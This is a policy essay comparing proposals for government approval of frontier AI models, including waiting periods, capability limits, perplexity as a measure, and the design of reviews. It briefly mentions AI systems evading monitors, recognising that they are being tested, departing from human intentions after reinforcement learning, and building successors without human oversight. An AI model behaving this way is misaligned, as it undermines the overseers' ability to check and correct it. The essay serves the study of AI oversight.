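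The most unusual part of Amodei's proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human intervention or understanding. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very wide ranges.

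Lifland's model can also be used to compare the voluntary steps that Anthropic has announced. A 14-day wait, which the company will try as an experiment, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A reviewer who compared only the announced lengths of the delays would therefore rank the two measures in the wrong order.

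In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The limits would not be enforceable without these details.

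### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI did suggest a measure. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, called pretraining. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. At one in four, the perplexity is 4, so lower is better. The quantity inside the brackets is the pretraining loss, which carries the same information as perplexity.

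Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants developers to use the perplexity measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. It also quotes a METR employee who thinks the measure is a much better basis for limits than computing power, which California's law uses, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

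Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

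Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse while keeping the model just as strong. A company restricted in pretraining would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

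Anthropic produced the scores and OpenAI is its main competitor, but the order of those four models is hardly controversial. City officials made a similar mistake when they measured software's risk by its price. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and also track a model's capability after all its training, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game all of these measures at once, though the reviewer would have to decide what to do when the results conflicted.

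### Capping risk or weighing benefits

The table compares the proposals by the choices on which the city ordinances differed. The last column matters most when a reviewer is short of time.

| Proposal | Who must justify | Standard | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malgieri and Pasquale's licence | Developer | Minimum standards, including appropriateness | Licensing agency | The system stays unlawful |
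| Drug-style approval | Developer | Benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | Government agency | No sale |
| Green's two-stage review | Agency that wants the algorithm | The algorithm suits the decision, and oversight works | Democratic body | No adoption |
| Safety-case approval | Developer | Risk is low enough | Outside auditors or a regulator | Development halts |
| Amodei's plan | Developer | No unacceptable risk | Government | A power to block implies that work may go on |
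| OpenAI's plan | Developer | Safeguards adequate for the next level | Not specified | The lab should stay below the limit |

Drug-style approval and Green's review require the reviewer to ask what the public gains. The licence does so in part, through its test of appropriateness. The other regimes set a limit on risk, and a system could pass one kind of test and fail the other.

Suppose a regulator refuses any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. One company offers a slightly better writing assistant, with a risk of 1 in 2,000 and benefits worth $1 billion. Another offers a model for discovering drugs, with a risk of 1 in 500 and benefits worth $100 billion. The regulator would approve the writing assistant and refuse the drug model. A regulator who weighed expected harm against benefits, and valued a catastrophe at $10 trillion, would put the expected harm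 at $5 billion for the writing assistant and $20 billion for the drug model, and so would refuse the first and approve the second. If the second regulator valued a catastrophe at $100 trillion, it would refuse both.

Balancing harms against benefits works poorly for catastrophes. Estimates of the value of privacy differ more than tenfold, but people at least have some experience of losing it. Nobody has a defensible monetary value for a disaster that might kill millions, and its probability is just as uncertain. The developer would also supply the forecast of benefits. A small change in the assumptions could reverse the regulator's decision. If the rule instead capped the probability of catastrophe, the regulator would have to estimate only that probability.

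A regulator who caps the risk of disaster from capable AI at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million has still weighed the benefits, and should explain why they justify that risk. In its original proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission avoided this question by telling developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, considered this unworkable and preferred a reasonableness test, which considers costs and benefits and openly depends on values.

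Capping each model's risk also does not cap the total risk. If developers released 50 models a year, each with exactly the permitted 1 in 1,000 risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be almost 5%. A regulator would also need an overall limit, and would have to consider the models' benefits again when deciding which ones deserved a share of it.

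The sensible approach is to cap catastrophic risks and apply a balancing test to everything else. The writing assistant would meet the cap, and its developer would then have to show that its benefits justified its effects on privacy or jobs. None of the November 2026 plans includes a balancing test, so, like California's law, they could allow diffuse harms.

### Few cases, and evidence the developer holds

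Few companies train frontier models, so an AI regulator would have far fewer cases than San Diego's volunteers. If six developers each submitted four models a year, an institute with 100 technical staff, each working 1,700 hours a year, could spend about 7,000 hours on each model. OIRA's staff have had very roughly 134 hours per review. Even if developers also had to file when they began training and internal use, as Amodei proposes, the institute could spend about 2,400 hours on each filing.

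Hours of work alone will not be enough. Developers want to hire the same people who can judge whether a training method might produce hidden goals. Some experiments take weeks no matter how many people work on them, so 7,000 hours of work are of little use if the company allows only twelve days. The developer also owns the model, the training records and the logs of what the model did inside the company.

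Withdrawing approval works less reliably for AI models than for cameras. San Diego's officers lost access to their license plate readers within a day of the council's vote. A developer can just as quickly switch off a model that runs only on its own machines, but it cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen. Westover points out that thieves could also take a company's training methods and build the dangerous model themselves, even if the company never built or released it.

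There is a case for requiring a review before training, although the reviewer would have to rely on forecasts because there would be no model to test. Kaplan observes that pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a model will be when its pretraining ends. An agency could permit a training run up to a forecast level and require the company to stop and report if the model passed it. The permit would have to cover reinforcement learning separately, since the forecast covers only pretraining.

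### Choices that shape a review

San Diego's board had no quorum for months, and departments were allowed to go ahead without its response. If a model were refused whenever the reviewer failed to respond, no one could get a model through by withholding resources from the reviewer. But an underfunded or hostile agency could then stop every new model by doing nothing, which would benefit companies whose older models were already on sale. The threat of refusal is also not credible when too much depends on the product, as with San Diego's emergency dispatch system, so the rule would work best for a new model that no hospital or business relies on yet.

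A reviewer who can gather evidence directly does not have to wait for it, unlike Oakland's privacy commission, which had to wait for the police emails. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have this power, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. They would resemble the privacy officers inside Homeland Security's programmes, but would need to work for an employer other than the company and be free to publish what they found. Giving evaluators the same access as employees also creates a security risk, because somebody could steal a model through any of them.

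Requiring officials to give written reasons when they override advice would take little effort. Seattle's council had no such duty when it kept licence plate scans for longer than its advisers wanted. An official might answer with a stock phrase, so the duty should require a reply to each finding. If an evaluator reported that a model had recognised that it was being tested, the official who approved the release would have to explain what other evidence made up for that. Lawyers would search these explanations for evidence after an accident, which could make officials cautious about what they wrote.

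San Diego could drop its plate readers more easily because their approval expired unless the council renewed it. But renewal can become a formality, as it did when the council kept 54 tools in one vote. A year is also too long for AI. Anthropic had replaced the model it released in February 2026 well before the following winter. Approval could expire when something important changed, such as when new software let the model act for longer without supervision. San Diego gave up the chance to review that kind of change when it exempted software that analyses footage from approved cameras. Frequent renewal would take up reviewers' time and make it harder for businesses that build on a model to plan.

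The reason to release a model in stages is that documents written before use contain little evidence of what a system does in practice. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions. Testers who run 1,000 sessions have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, but a limited release with 30,000 sessions has a 95% chance of producing at least one case, though someone must still recognise it in the logs. Each stage needs a limit on users and an end date, because otherwise a developer could call a full release an early stage, much as Immigration and Customs Enforcement relabelled a working tool as a pilot. A limited release does not protect against a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

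Funded staff would narrow the gap between spending on writing justifications and spending on checking them. For federal rules, the ratio was about 35 to 1. The staff would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and who pays for them matters more than the amount. American drug companies have paid fees towards FDA reviews since 1992, and a similar fee would spare an AI regulator yearly fights over its budget. But a regulator funded by developers' fees has a reason to keep developers satisfied, so the fee should not depend on whether or how quickly the regulator grants approval.

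Every approval law also needs an exception for emergencies. A developer might have to change a model overnight to stop criminals from exploiting it. The exception should be narrow, because Oakland's police used their emergency exception for a planned drone flight. A named official could allow the change for a few days, after which the permission would end automatically. The official would have to notify the reviewer at once. Some real emergencies would outlast the exception, and the developer would have to stop or seek approval while still dealing with the emergency.

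These measures depend on one another. Refusal by default is dangerous without funded staff, and staff can do little without the evidence. If a legislature could adopt only one measure, the record supports choosing direct access to evidence, because the others all depend on someone knowing what the system has done.

### The case against prior approval

Delay is the most direct drawback of requiring approval. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls losing a father to a disease that became curable a few years later. As a hypothetical example, if advanced AI would bring benefits of $3 trillion a year, a four-month delay would cost $1 trillion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least one percentage point.

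Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule beside the stakes of too little. Grace also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, because people would not forget about something so valuable. Grace's argument is convincing to someone who thinks the risk of disaster is several per cent and review would remove a good part of it, but someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, or that reviewers would approve everything anyway, has no reason to accept the delay. Westover's criticism of safety cases is troubling because it implies that the public could put up with the delay and get no protection.

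Lifland agrees that risk assessment currently can't avoid contested judgement calls, but still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities. An imperfect reviewer has some value if it sometimes finds a fault, but it does harm if its approval makes everyone else stop looking, so Amodei is right that companies should remain liable after they have complied.

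David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, while the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million review would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million.

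A law could exempt small developers, as California does for its heavier duties and as Malgieri and Pasquale would at first. This works if only the largest models are dangerous, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller ones too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A law based on tested capability would cover small models only if they were dangerous, though someone would have to pay for a quick first test of each one.

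Suspicion of Amodei's motives is also reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei suggested slowing it. Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself is an argument for an independent reviewer, and Amodei also wants the limits in law. Yet the leading companies' support has achieved little so far. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but by VandeHei and Allen's count, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. According to Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, this is partly because nobody has settled what "pacing" would mean, so opponents and supporters argue about different policies.

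The hardest objection is that American companies might wait for approval while Chinese ones carried on, which Amodei gives as a reason against a complete pause. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) answers that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. Westover puts the American lead at several months. Lifland's estimates imply that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay American companies by two to five months. That might use up most of the lead if Chinese developers did not slow down at all, but much less of it if they depend on American progress as heavily as Westover and Lifland believe.

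Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. On this view, a national approval law can slow progress for some of that time, but only an international agreement could slow it for long enough. The agreement's inspectors would need access to developers' records in countries that have strong reasons to hide them.
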